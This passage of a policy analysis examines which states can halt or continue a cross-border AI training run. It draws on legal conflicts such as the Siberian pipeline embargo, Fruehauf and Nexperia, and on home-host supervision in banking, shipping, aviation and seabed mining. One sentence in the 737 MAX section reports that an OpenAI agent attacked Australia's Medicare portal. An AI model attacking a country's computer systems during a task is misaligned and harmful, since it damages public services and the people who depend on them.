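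Losing the Malaysian cluster would not necessarily end the run. The developer could take its latest checkpoint home and continue training on chips already in China, including Huawei-made ones. Training there would probably be slower, but neither Malaysia nor the American suppliers could observe it.

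## What happens when two countries give opposite orders?

China wants its developers' runs in Malaysia to continue, and the United States is trying to stop them through the data centers and their suppliers. Friendly governments could clash too. Washington might conclude that a model at Stargate UAE had passed a capability trigger, while Abu Dhabi thought the tests were wrong. No two governments are publicly known to have given a developer opposite orders about a training run, but companies in other industries have received such orders since the 1960s.

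### Who can carry out each order

| Order | Who can carry it out | Time needed if they act at once | What could delay or undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home state orders a halt | The developer's engineers, from their own offices | Minutes | The developer goes to court, or the host seizes the cluster |
| The host state orders a halt | Police and local staff, by disconnecting the network and the power | Hours | The developer resumes from a checkpoint elsewhere |
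| The provider state orders a halt | The cloud provider, by closing the account | Minutes | The customer sues, or another government puts pressure on the provider |
| The chip-controlling state orders a halt | The data-center operator | Minutes, though the operator may first negotiate for weeks | The operator needs no more chips and refuses |
| Any state orders the run to continue | The developer, the provider and the host together | No fixed time | Any of them refuses |

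Suppose the United States ordered OpenAI to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi and the United Arab Emirates ordered it to continue. Once OpenAI's engineers had stopped the run, the Emirates could not restart it without people who knew how to operate it. The Emirates could fine OpenAI, sue it for breach of contract or seize its property, but they would need a strong motive, such as an investment in OpenAI or a plan to run public services on the new model.

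If the Emirates ordered the halt instead, the United States could do little to help OpenAI in time. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies give priority to defence contracts, but such an order would not restore power to the data centre in Abu Dhabi. Washington would have to bargain with the Emirates, perhaps by holding back the next shipment of chips.

A third country can also stop a run that the home and host states both accept. If Parliament let ministers order cloud providers to suspend customers, they could order the British company Nscale to cut off OpenAI at Stargate Norway, even if Norway and the United States wanted the run to continue. OpenAI could sue, as the refiner Nayara did when Microsoft cut off its services. Microsoft reconnected Nayara after about eight days, but a break that long would add more than a third to a three-week run.

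The state that controls the chips' export usually has the least power over a training run in progress. If a French developer rented chips from Core42 in Abu Dhabi, BIS would need a rule that covered such a customer, and would then depend on Core42 to obey it.

### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and barred American companies from supplying its oil and gas industry, including a planned gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. European governments objected because they wanted the gas and the pipeline work.

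Sensor Nederland was a Dutch company with an American parent. A French company ordered 2,400 strings of geophones from it for delivery to the Soviet Union, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a summary for law students. Geophones detect ground vibrations and help prospectors find oil and gas, so the embargo covered them even though they were not pipeline parts. Sensor said it had to respect the embargo, and the French company sued it in The Hague.

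On 17 September 1982 the Dutch court ordered Sensor to deliver. It applied Dutch law to the contract, then asked whether international law supported the American ban. *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (2021), the law report, lists nationality, the protective principle and effects among the grounds the court considered. Nationality did not justify the ban because Sensor was incorporated in the Netherlands, and a 1956 treaty with the United States treated such companies as Dutch. The judge thought the embargo served American foreign policy rather than the narrower security interests that the protective principle covers. He also saw no direct effect in the United States from a sale of geophones to the Soviet Union.

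A Dutch court could use the same argument about nationality if OpenAI trained through a subsidiary registered in Amsterdam. The court might take the American security interest more seriously if the model could help people make biological weapons. If it ruled against the American order, it could make the subsidiary honor its contract with a data center, but it could not make engineers in San Francisco supply the software and the weights.

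Other European governments went further than the Dutch court. Britain forbade four companies to comply with the embargo. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver compressors it had built for the pipeline, and the first three shipped in August. The United States then barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology. The Texas parent reportedly also cut off the French engineers' access to technical data on a computer in Pittsburgh. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them.

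France could get the compressors shipped because they were finished and already in France, while the Americans could withhold the data because they controlled the computer. A partly trained model is more like the data than the compressors, as long as the developer can lock the weights and stop the training run from its home country.

### An administrator for Fruehauf

A French court went further still in 1965, when it took the management of Fruehauf-France away from its American owners. Shareholders linked to the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of the company. The truck maker Berliet had ordered trailers and other equipment from it for export to China, as Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy* describes. The United States had an embargo on China, and the Treasury told the Detroit corporation to have the contract suspended.

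Berliet refused to cancel. The French directors went to a commercial court, which in February 1965 appointed a temporary administrator to run Fruehauf-France for three months and carry out the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May. It reasoned that breaking the contract could expose the company to ruinous damages and put more than 600 people out of work, and that the court could protect the company against its own majority shareholders. The Treasury then dropped its demand because the Detroit parent company no longer controlled the subsidiary.

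The administrator succeeded because the factory, the materials and the workers were all in France. An administrator at a French data center could direct the local staff and keep the power on, but continuing a training run would also require the developer's software, readable weights, and people who understood both.

### Europe's ban on obeying foreign sanctions

In 1996 the European Union made this kind of resistance a general rule. Its Blocking Statute, a response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, lists particular foreign laws in an annex. Companies incorporated in the EU may not comply with those laws, and European courts may not enforce foreign decisions based on them. A company that suffers a loss because someone applied a listed law can claim damages.

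In the leading case, Iran's state-owned Bank Melli bought telephone and internet services in Germany from a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, and always paid on time. In November 2018 the United States restored sanctions against anyone who did business with the bank, even outside America. Telekom cancelled all the contracts within days. A Hamburg court ordered it to respect the notice periods, so it gave notice without stating a reason. About half of the group's turnover came from the United States and, according to Lieberknecht, it was seeking American approval at the time for a multi-billion-dollar merger with Sprint.

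In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the ban on compliance applies even if no American official has given the company an order. A company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey a listed law, it must prove that it had another reason. If it cannot, a national court may annul the termination, unless doing so would cause the company disproportionate loss. The company's position is weaker if it never asked the European Commission for permission to comply.

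German courts have since applied the ban to a bank. According to Tehran Bureau's *German court rebukes bank over U.S. sanctions compliance*, an appeal court in Frankfurt ruled in June 2025 that the bank owed compensation to a customer of more than 30 years. The bank had closed his accounts soon after the United States put him on a sanctions list.

The annex to the EU's blocking statute lists only American sanctions laws, so the statute would not currently prevent a European data center from obeying an American order to halt AI training. The Commission could add the law behind such an order to the annex. The statute would then apply to an OpenAI subsidiary incorporated in Ireland, but not to its American parent. It might also apply to an American engineer visiting a German site, because it covers people acting in a professional capacity within the EU. That engineer might break European law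 if she ended the training run to comply with the American order.

The statute lets a company ask the Commission for permission to comply with a listed law. The Commission considers, among other things, whether there is a threat to safety, security or human life, so a developer with alarming test results could make a good case. But asking for permission does not automatically suspend the ban on complying. Germany's highest civil court said in March 2025 that judges must themselves weigh the interests at stake while an application is pending.

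The Commission can also take a long time to invoke the statute in a new dispute. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as an institution. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission to use the statute before 7 April 2027, when an American exemption for some dealings with the court expires. On 4 December, eight weeks after the sanctions, the EU's justice commissioner still would not say whether the Commission would use it, according to Anews' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026). By then the Commission had told European companies to continue serving the court.

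### How American courts treat a foreign order

An American judge first asks whether the company could have obeyed both countries. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), British reinsurers accused of breaking American competition law argued that their conduct was legal in Britain. The Supreme Court found no true conflict, because British law allowed the conduct but did not require it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not resist an American halt order merely because Emirati law permitted the run.

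When the conflict is real, judges may consider comity, the respect that one country's courts give to another country's laws and interests. The Supreme Court discussed it in *Aérospatiale* (1987), where French aircraft makers said French law forbade them to hand over documents for an American lawsuit. The Court held that American judges could still order disclosure, but should weigh how important and specific the request was, where the documents came from, whether the information was available another way, and what each country had at stake. A judge could use similar factors if the host's law forbade OpenAI to send a checkpoint to American testers.

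Foreign state compulsion is a narrower defence, available to a company that broke American law because another government forced it to. Under the Restatement (Fourth), a court may excuse the violation or reduce the penalty if the company was likely to face severe penalties abroad and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. An American court accepted this defence in 1970, after Venezuela told oil companies not to supply a particular American buyer.

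Judges look closely at what the foreign government required. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), a federal judge rejected the defence in a prosecution over sales to Cuba. Canadian, British and EU blocking laws forbade companies to refuse trade because of the American embargo, but did not force anyone to sell to Cuba. In a case about Chinese vitamin C makers, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that judges should respect a foreign government's account of its own law but need not treat it as conclusive. The makers won in 2021, 16 years after the first complaint, because an appeals court decided that Chinese law had required them to fix prices.

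OpenAI would therefore have a weak defence if it ignored an American halt order because the Emirates wanted the run to continue. It would need to show that a binding Emirati order required it to continue, that disobeying carried a severe penalty, and that it had tried to resolve the conflict. The American government would also argue that sending or withholding a command from San Francisco is conduct in the United States. OpenAI would have a much better defence if an American customer sued it for late delivery after Emirati police had shut down the cluster.

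These doctrines mainly determine who pays after the event. A judge could suspend a halt order while considering them, but would probably hesitate if the government had credible evidence that the model was dangerous.

### Nexperia

The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia shows what can happen when a country takes control of a company from its foreign owner. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and that American officials later warned the Dutch of further measures unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng.

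On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister took the power to overrule the company's decisions, citing the security of chip supplies. In October the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that handles disputes over company management, suspended Zhang and put the voting rights of Wingtech's shares under independent administration, so control of the company in Europe changed hands.

Nexperia finished many of its chips at a plant in China. Beijing blocked exports from that plant in October, and carmakers including Honda had to stop some production, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. The Chinese unit later complained that the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs it makes into finished chips. Headquarters replied that the unit was ignoring its instructions. Each side could interrupt the other's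 work without being able to run the whole company.

China lifted its export ban after Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. In November the Dutch minister gave up his special powers as a gesture of goodwill. But Wingtech did not get Nexperia back, because the court's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company's management, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026).

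The two countries' courts then began to give opposite orders. A court in the Chinese city of Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets and its stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days. The penalty for breaching most duties is €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's filing, as reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

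More than a year after the intervention, the dispute is still unresolved. The officials who run Nexperia for the Dutch court say Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries and has in effect separated them from the rest of the group. They are adding production in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the lost supply. If the Emirates took over a training cluster, they might likewise gain the building and machines quickly but lose the people and supplies abroad that the work depended on.

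### Is it easier to stop a run than to continue it?

A training run needs the developer's staff and software, the host's site and electricity, and the provider's service. Any one of these parties can stop the run by withdrawing, but none can keep it going alone. In this respect, an order to halt is easier to carry out than an order to continue.

The European cases show the limit of that advantage. American halt orders failed at Dresser France and Fruehauf because everything needed to finish the work was already in France. A host could try to put itself in France's position by seizing a cluster with the model on it.

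Police would have to cut the site's outside connection before entering, because OpenAI could otherwise end the job or erase the encryption keys within minutes. They would also have to keep the power on. The training software normally needs the weights in readable form while it runs, so a readable copy might still be in the chips' memory. The training data would probably be on site too, since 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each take up only 60 terabytes.

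The job might then continue without the developer for a while. Software handled nearly all the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, but Meta's engineers were monitoring it, so this doesn't prove that outsiders could manage a run. A run that used reinforcement learning might depend on external servers and stop as soon as it lost access to them.

To continue for longer, the host would need competent staff. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released a model with 180 billion weights in 2023, so its engineers would understand much of what they found. They might still struggle with a larger model and unfamiliar software, and they would have to replace broken chips without help from American suppliers. A country with its own frontier laboratory would have a better chance.

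If a model had already passed a capability trigger, a readable copy of its weights would be dangerous even if the host never finished the training. An American order that ended the run but left the host with that copy would not remove the danger.

Developers could make seizure harder by designing a training run to stop unless it received a new, digitally signed permission from headquarters every hour. The software would also have to erase the readable weights from memory when the run stopped. This design would strengthen the home state's halt order, since the host would end the run if it cut the connection. But it would also give a foreign company a remote off switch for an expensive site on the host's territory, and a broken cable could trigger the switch. The host would probably want to negotiate the terms of this arrangement before construction.

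### The cost of many vetoes

When more governments can halt a training run, a dangerous run is more likely to be stopped, but so is a safe one. Suppose each government had a 50 percent chance of stopping a dangerous run and a 5 percent chance of wrongly stopping a safe one. If they judged independently, two governments would stop 75 percent of dangerous runs and about 10 percent of safe ones. Four governments would stop 94 percent of dangerous runs and 19 percent of safe ones. In practice, governments would often rely on the same test results, so each extra government would add less protection than in this hypothetical example.

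Governments would order some halts for reasons unrelated to safety. On 24 July 2026, the day after the EU sanctioned 14 companies from China and Hong Kong, China banned supplying Chinese goods with both civilian and military uses to 14 European companies. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the ban also applied to resellers outside China. A government with power over a training run could use that power in the same way. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $6 million a day, so even threatening a two-week halt could give the government bargaining power. Outsiders would find it hard to expose a false safety justification if the tests behind it were secret.

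If governments often halted runs to gain an advantage in trade talks, developers and other governments would have less reason to believe a real warning. Developers would also prefer sites where fewer governments could interfere, even if those governments were less able to assess a model.

A company facing penalties from two countries will usually obey the one that can hurt it more. Telekom, for example, risked a fine of up to €500,000 in Germany for breaking the Blocking Statute, but its group earned about half its turnover in the United States. OpenAI depends even more on the United States, where it has its headquarters, most of its staff and its main investors, so it would probably obey an American halt order over an Emirati objection. A developer whose chips, money and customers were mostly in the Gulf might make the opposite choice.

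## How have other fields divided responsibility between home and host countries?

Banks, shipowners, airlines and mining companies worked across borders long before AI developers did, and governments had to decide which country would check what. They divided the work differently in each industry. In banking, shipping and aviation, governments changed the division after a disaster exposed a gap. They set rules for seabed mining before commercial mining had begun.

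### Banking: who supervises a foreign office?

In June 1974 German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank, after it had received German marks for that day's currency trades but before it had paid the dollars it owed in New York. Central bankers from the rich economies in the Group of Ten responded by creating the Basel Committee to coordinate bank supervision. In September 1975 the Committee agreed on a short set of guidelines known as the Concordat (reprinted in full in Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking*, 1981). Its basic aim was to ensure that no bank's foreign office escaped supervision.

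The Basle Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), which revised the Concordat, divides supervisory work by type of office and type of risk, as shown below. It covers branches, which are part of the parent bank; subsidiaries, which are separate companies; and joint ventures, which have several parents. Solvency means a bank's assets exceed its debts, and liquidity means it has enough ready money to pay those debts as they fall due.

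| Type of foreign office | Main supervisor of its solvency | Main supervisor of its liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Home country | Host country |
| Subsidiary | Home and host countries jointly | Host country |
| Joint venture | Country where it is incorporated, normally the host | Country where it is incorporated, normally the host |

This division is based on what each supervisor can see. Host officials know the local money market and can monitor a bank's cash daily. But nobody can judge whether a branch is solvent without examining the whole bank, so the home country is responsible for supervising solvency.

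The 1983 revision followed the 1982 collapse of Banco Ambrosiano, a large Italian bank whose Luxembourg holding company had stopped paying its debts. Italy's central bank declined to support a Luxembourg company, and Luxembourg's officials answered that a holding company was not a bank. In the revision, the Committee asked home supervisors to judge each bank on its worldwide business, which is called consolidated supervision. It said that if the host's supervision was inadequate, the home authority should extend its own or discourage the bank from staying. If the home country's supervision was inadequate, the host should discourage the bank's local operations or, where it had the power, forbid them. These were still only guidelines, and bank-secrecy laws could prevent home supervisors from getting the information they needed.

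### BCCI, the bank that nobody supervised as a whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries when supervisors closed it in July 1991. The Bank for International Settlements' *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992) describes BCCI's structure. A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks. One, also registered in Luxembourg, had 47 branches in 15 countries. The other, licensed in the Cayman Islands, had 63 branches in 28 countries. Other companies in the group ran the remaining 255 or so offices.

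On paper, the Concordat covered all of this. Luxembourg was the home country of the holding company and of one of the banks, but neither company did any banking there. BCCI's managers worked in London for most of its existence. According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the affair, the Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. The Cayman authorities did not regulate the banks they licensed. BCCI also split its accounts between two audit firms, so for years no auditor saw the whole group either.

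Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland set up a joint "college" in 1988 to coordinate their supervision of BCCI, and others joined later. Each member remained responsible only for its own part of the group. In spring 1990 the auditors Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England about heavy loan losses and evidence of fraud. In April the Bank agreed to a rescue in which the government of Abu Dhabi would cover the losses, and it let BCCI move its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi. The Senate investigators found that the Bank also withheld information the US Federal Reserve had asked for, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. The supervisors closed BCCI only after another Price Waterhouse report, in June 1991, alleged widespread fraud.

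A British inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham judged the Bank of England less severely than the Senate investigators did. According to the government's summary in Hansard (1992), Bingham found no conspiracy or cover-up but concluded that the Bank had relied on Luxembourg to take the lead for too long and should have pursued its own leads harder. The Senate investigators gave most of the credit for the closure to a criminal investigation by Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney. Both inquiries found that BCCI's structure had hidden its business from its supervisors.

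The closure required several governments to act at once. On 5 July 1991, authorities in Luxembourg, London, the Cayman Islands, New York and California moved against the bank, and Luxembourg asked the other host countries to do the same. If some branches had stayed open, their customers could have withdrawn money at the expense of customers elsewhere. A similar problem arises when a developer subject to a halt order keeps checkpoints in several countries.

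### The host's right to refuse

In 1992 the Basle Committee turned parts of the Concordat into its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups*. Under these standards, every international bank should have a home supervisor capable of supervising the whole group. The home supervisor must receive information on the bank's worldwide business and verify that it is reliable, through on-site examinations if necessary. It must also be able to block corporate structures that hide the bank's finances and stop the bank from opening offices in particular countries. A new foreign office needs the consent of both the home and host supervisors, who should first agree that each may gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's territory.

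The host judges whether the home authority is good enough by looking at its legal powers, practices and past record. If the home authority falls short and isn't working to improve, the host should either keep the bank out or supervise its local offices alone. The two authorities can also agree to divide the work differently for a particular bank. If neither raises the matter, the Committee assumes that both accept the Concordat's division, so an authority can no longer claim that it never took on the responsibility.

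*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an American law journal article, argued that the new standards did little to improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. Supervisors were still reporting problems in applying the standards four years later, and the Basle Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) proposed remedies. The strongest part of the 1992 reform, the host's right to refuse, would be harder to use for AI training. A foreign bank needs permission before it opens an office, so the host can ask who supervises it before deciding. A developer that rents chips in an existing data center normally needs no such permission, because the host's permit covers the building and its operator.

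### The Icelandic branches

European law had removed that right to refuse for banks from the European Economic Area, where a licence from one member country lets a bank open branches in all the others. In October 2006 the Icelandic bank Landsbanki began offering online savings accounts in Britain through its London branch, under the name Icesave. *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), from Iceland's parliamentary inquiry, the Special Investigation Commission, found that the bank chose a branch because British rules would have limited how freely a subsidiary could send the money to the rest of the group.

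This choice also made Iceland's regulator the main supervisor. Icesave deposits grew from £774.5 million at the end of 2006 to £4.9 billion in January 2008. By mid-2007 the London branch held £5.5 billion in total deposits, while Iceland's central bank had foreign reserves of £1.2 billion, so it could not have rescued the branch. The Commission found no evidence that the Icelandic authorities had assessed this risk when the accounts began or as they grew.

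Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) still had one important task, supervising the branch's liquidity, but it had given Landsbanki a concession, valid until 2011, that left this to the parent bank and the Icelandic regulator. In March 2008, after customers had begun to withdraw their money, the FSA told the bank it wanted to take the task back. It also discussed moving the accounts into a British subsidiary. Landsbanki's lawyers had estimated that the safest way to do this would take six months, and according to the bank's chief executive, the FSA insisted that 20 percent of the bank's assets move with the deposits. The accounts had not been moved when the branch closed on 6 October.

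The host used its stronger powers only at that point. On 8 October the British Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain under an anti-terrorism law. Two days later, the FSA's *First Supervisory Notice* (2008) required the branch to preserve its records and cooperate with the British compensation scheme.

Host-country supervision was not enough on its own to prevent failure. The British subsidiary of Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, failed in the same week even though the FSA supervised it. The economist John Kay, in *Do not depend on Otherland to apply the rules*, concluded that home-country and host-country regulation had both failed. The subsidiary was legally separate from its failing parent but still connected to it. The FSA's *UK's Financial Services Authority Statement on Kaupthing Singer and Friedlander* describes a later investigation into how the subsidiary had managed its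 cash in light of that relationship.

The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, argued afterwards that hosts should receive full information about a foreign bank's whole group and be able to restrict its branches if the home regulator did not deal with weaknesses, according to City A.M.'s *Turner*. British regulators now expect foreign banks that hold large amounts of ordinary savings in Britain to do so through a subsidiary. The euro countries went further by having the European Central Bank directly supervise their largest banks since 2014, which removes much of the division between home and host within the euro area.

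### Shipping: the flag and the port

A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, called the flag state. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the flag state must ensure that its ships are seaworthy, have qualified crews, and undergo regular surveys. On the high seas, other countries normally may not interfere with them. Many flag states leave the surveys to classification societies, private organisations that the shipowners pay, but remain responsible for the result.

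Shipowners can choose their flag state. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register foreign-owned ships for a fee, and together they have more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage. Critics call such registers flags of convenience. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define it. In the *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other countries could not refuse to recognise a ship's nationality just because the link looked weak.

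In March 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* was on its way to Rotterdam when its steering failed in a storm, and it ran aground off Brittany with about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. The ship belonged to an American oil group and flew the Liberian flag. The oil washed up on the beaches of France, which had had no part in checking the ship.

In the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports and share the results, while leaving flag states responsible for their ships. An inspector first checks the ship's certificates and general condition, then inspects it in more detail if there are clear grounds to suspect a problem. The inspector can detain a dangerous ship until the owner has repaired it, and the authorities can ban a ship after repeated detentions. They apply the same standards to ships from countries that never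 joined the relevant safety treaties, so a flag state can't gain an advantage for its ships by staying out.

The authorities also publish each flag's record on a white, grey or black list, as in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Ships are more likely to be inspected if their flag has a poor record. Inspections take up the owner's time, which gives flag states a commercial reason to improve even though nobody can force them to.

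Inspectors detained ships in 4.25 percent of inspections in 2022, according to the same annual report. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) gives rates of 3.81 percent for 2023, 4.03 percent for 2024 and 4.18 percent for 2025. The authorities issued 19 bans in 2025, according to the Paris MoU (2026), up from the 15 reported for 2024 in Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*. Because inspectors concentrate on ships they already consider risky, the detention rates do not show what share of all ships is unsafe, and a higher rate could mean worse ships or better selection. In the Asia-Pacific region, which has a similar agreement, the detention rate fell in 2025 while inspections reached a record 35,546, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

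Port inspections also miss ships that avoid the ports where they would be inspected. A growing number of ships sail with fraudulent registrations, so the country whose flag they fly may never have registered them. The Paris committee acknowledged in May 2026 that its inspections could do little about ships that avoid its ports, according to Crew Mirror's *Paris MoU Targets Fraudulent Certificates in Maritime Sector*.

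Port states have power over foreign ships because owners need their harbours, just as a host state has power over a developer that needs its electricity and land. But governments have agreed on detailed standards for lifeboats, fire pumps and hull thickness, and one port inspector can check most of these in a day. Governments have no comparable agreement on how to test whether a model is dangerous.

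### Aviation: design, registration and airspace

Several countries share responsibility for an airliner. The state of design, which for Boeing is the United States, approves the aircraft type. The state of registry, where the owner has registered the individual aircraft, certifies that it is fit to fly. Each country also has sovereignty over its own airspace. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country's requirements meet the international minimum, which saves every government from repeating the manufacturer's tests.

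The arrangement worked well for airlines that registered their aircraft at home, but poorly for leased aircraft. A leasing company might register an aircraft in Bermuda and rent it to an airline in Russia, thousands of kilometres from the officials responsible for it. In 1980 governments therefore agreed on Article 83 bis, an amendment that took effect in 1997. It lets the state of registry transfer some or all of its safety duties to the country where the airline has its main place of business. Other countries that have accepted the amendment must respect the transfer once they are notified of it. The state of registry is then no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred.

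Such an agreement works only while the two countries cooperate. Under Bermuda's agreement with Russia, Bermuda still certified the aircraft as airworthy. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions cut off much of the information and access Bermuda relied on, so it suspended the airworthiness certificates of hundreds of aircraft that Russian airlines were using. Russia passed a law allowing its airlines to put leased aircraft on the Russian register and kept many of them flying, although the Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two countries.

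### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX tested how far other countries should trust the state of design. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused software that Boeing added to the new model to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft and left much of the detailed work to Boeing employees. After the crash, the FAA estimated that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software.

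An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed another 157 people. The next day, China told its airlines to ground their 737 MAX aircraft. On 12 March, Britain closed its airspace to the plane, and the European Union's safety agency suspended 737 MAX flights in Europe. That evening, the FAA still saw no basis for grounding it. Canada acted on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the two crashes, and the FAA grounded the plane a few hours later.

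The countries that first grounded the Boeing 737 MAX knew less about the aircraft than the FAA did. They acted because a new model had crashed twice in under five months and nobody had a convincing explanation. The FAA wanted evidence that linked the crashes, which would be a reasonable standard if a grounding did as much harm as another crash. It was also the regulator closest to the manufacturer, and its earlier decisions were now in question.

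In 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's control over certification work by manufacturers' employees. Other regulators also became less willing to accept the FAA's judgment. The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, while the European agency did its own review and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the aircraft until January 2023.

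Like the FAA, a developer's home country could have both the best access to the evidence and the closest ties to the company. But countries that doubted the FAA could protect themselves by banning the aircraft from their airspace. A country that distrusts the tests on a model running on a cluster in Abu Dhabi has no equivalent protection, because an agent there could attack the country's computers over the internet, as an OpenAI agent did with Australia's Medicare portal.

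### Seabed mining: the sponsoring state

No country owns the deep seabed beyond national limits. The International Seabed Authority issues contracts to explore or mine it. A private company also needs a sponsoring country, which must have joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea and must either give the company its nationality or effectively control it. Article 139 of the Convention, reprinted in *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019), requires the sponsor to ensure that the company follows the Convention's rules on the seabed. Under Article 153, the Authority also exercises control over the work.

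In 2008, companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga applied for exploration contracts. Nauru, an island state with roughly 10,000 people at the time, feared that a claim for environmental damage could exceed what it could pay. On 6 May 2010, at Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority's council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to explain what sponsors must do (ITLOS, *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities*). The chamber's eleven judges gave a unanimous opinion in February 2011 (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17*, 2011).

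The Chamber held that a sponsor must take care to secure the company's good behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, an application of the due-diligence duty in general international law. The sponsor needs laws, officials to enforce them, and courts in which victims can claim compensation; a contract with the company is not enough. It must also make sure that the company assesses the environmental impact, and must take more care when the activity is riskier.

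A sponsor that has done all this does not have to pay if the company causes damage anyway. If the company can't pay either, the victims may get nothing. The judges recognised this gap and suggested that the Authority might set up a compensation fund.

Nauru had hoped that a poor country would have lighter duties, but the Chamber refused to lower the general standard. Poisel (2012), in *Deep Seabed Mining*, notes that the highest standard of due diligence applies to developed and developing sponsors alike. The judges reasoned that companies would otherwise set up subsidiaries in the countries with the weakest rules, making them "sponsoring States of convenience". The Chamber's one concession was that what a country must do to act with precaution when the science is uncertain can depend on its abilities.

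The opinion led Tonga to pass a seabed minerals act in 2014 and Nauru to pass one in 2015. But these laws do not give a small government the ships and scientists it needs to inspect work several kilometres under the Pacific. Nauru's contractor belongs to The Metals Company, which is registered in Canada. In practice, the Authority has accepted the country where a contractor is registered as its sponsor, without requiring the parent company's country to share the duty.

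In April 2025 The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to the US government for permission to mine the international seabed under a 1980 American law. The United States has never joined the Convention, so the application needed neither a sponsor nor the Authority's approval. In July the Authority's council responded by asking its legal and technical commission to examine whether existing contractors were meeting their obligations. The Chamber had tried to stop companies from shopping among the Convention's members for a lenient sponsor, but it could not bind a country outside the Convention.

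A developer could likewise train through a subsidiary registered in a country with few people able to test a frontier model. Under the Chamber's reasoning, that country's lack of experts would not excuse it from supervising the company. AI training differs because no international authority owns the site or grants the right to use it. Every data center on land is in some country's territory, so a government can host a run without anyone else's permission.

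### What recurs, and what does not

| Field | Government with the main duty | How others can step in | Can governments transfer the duty by agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Home country for the whole group, with a share for the host | The host refuses or restricts the bank | Yes, case by case |
| Shipping | Flag state | Port states inspect, detain or ban the ship | No general right, though flag states can hire private surveyors |
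| Aviation | State of design for the type, state of registry for each aircraft | Other states ground their own aircraft or close their airspace | Yes, for leased aircraft, under Article 83 bis |
| Seabed mining | Sponsoring state | The Seabed Authority suspends or ends the contract | No, but the company can look for a new sponsor |

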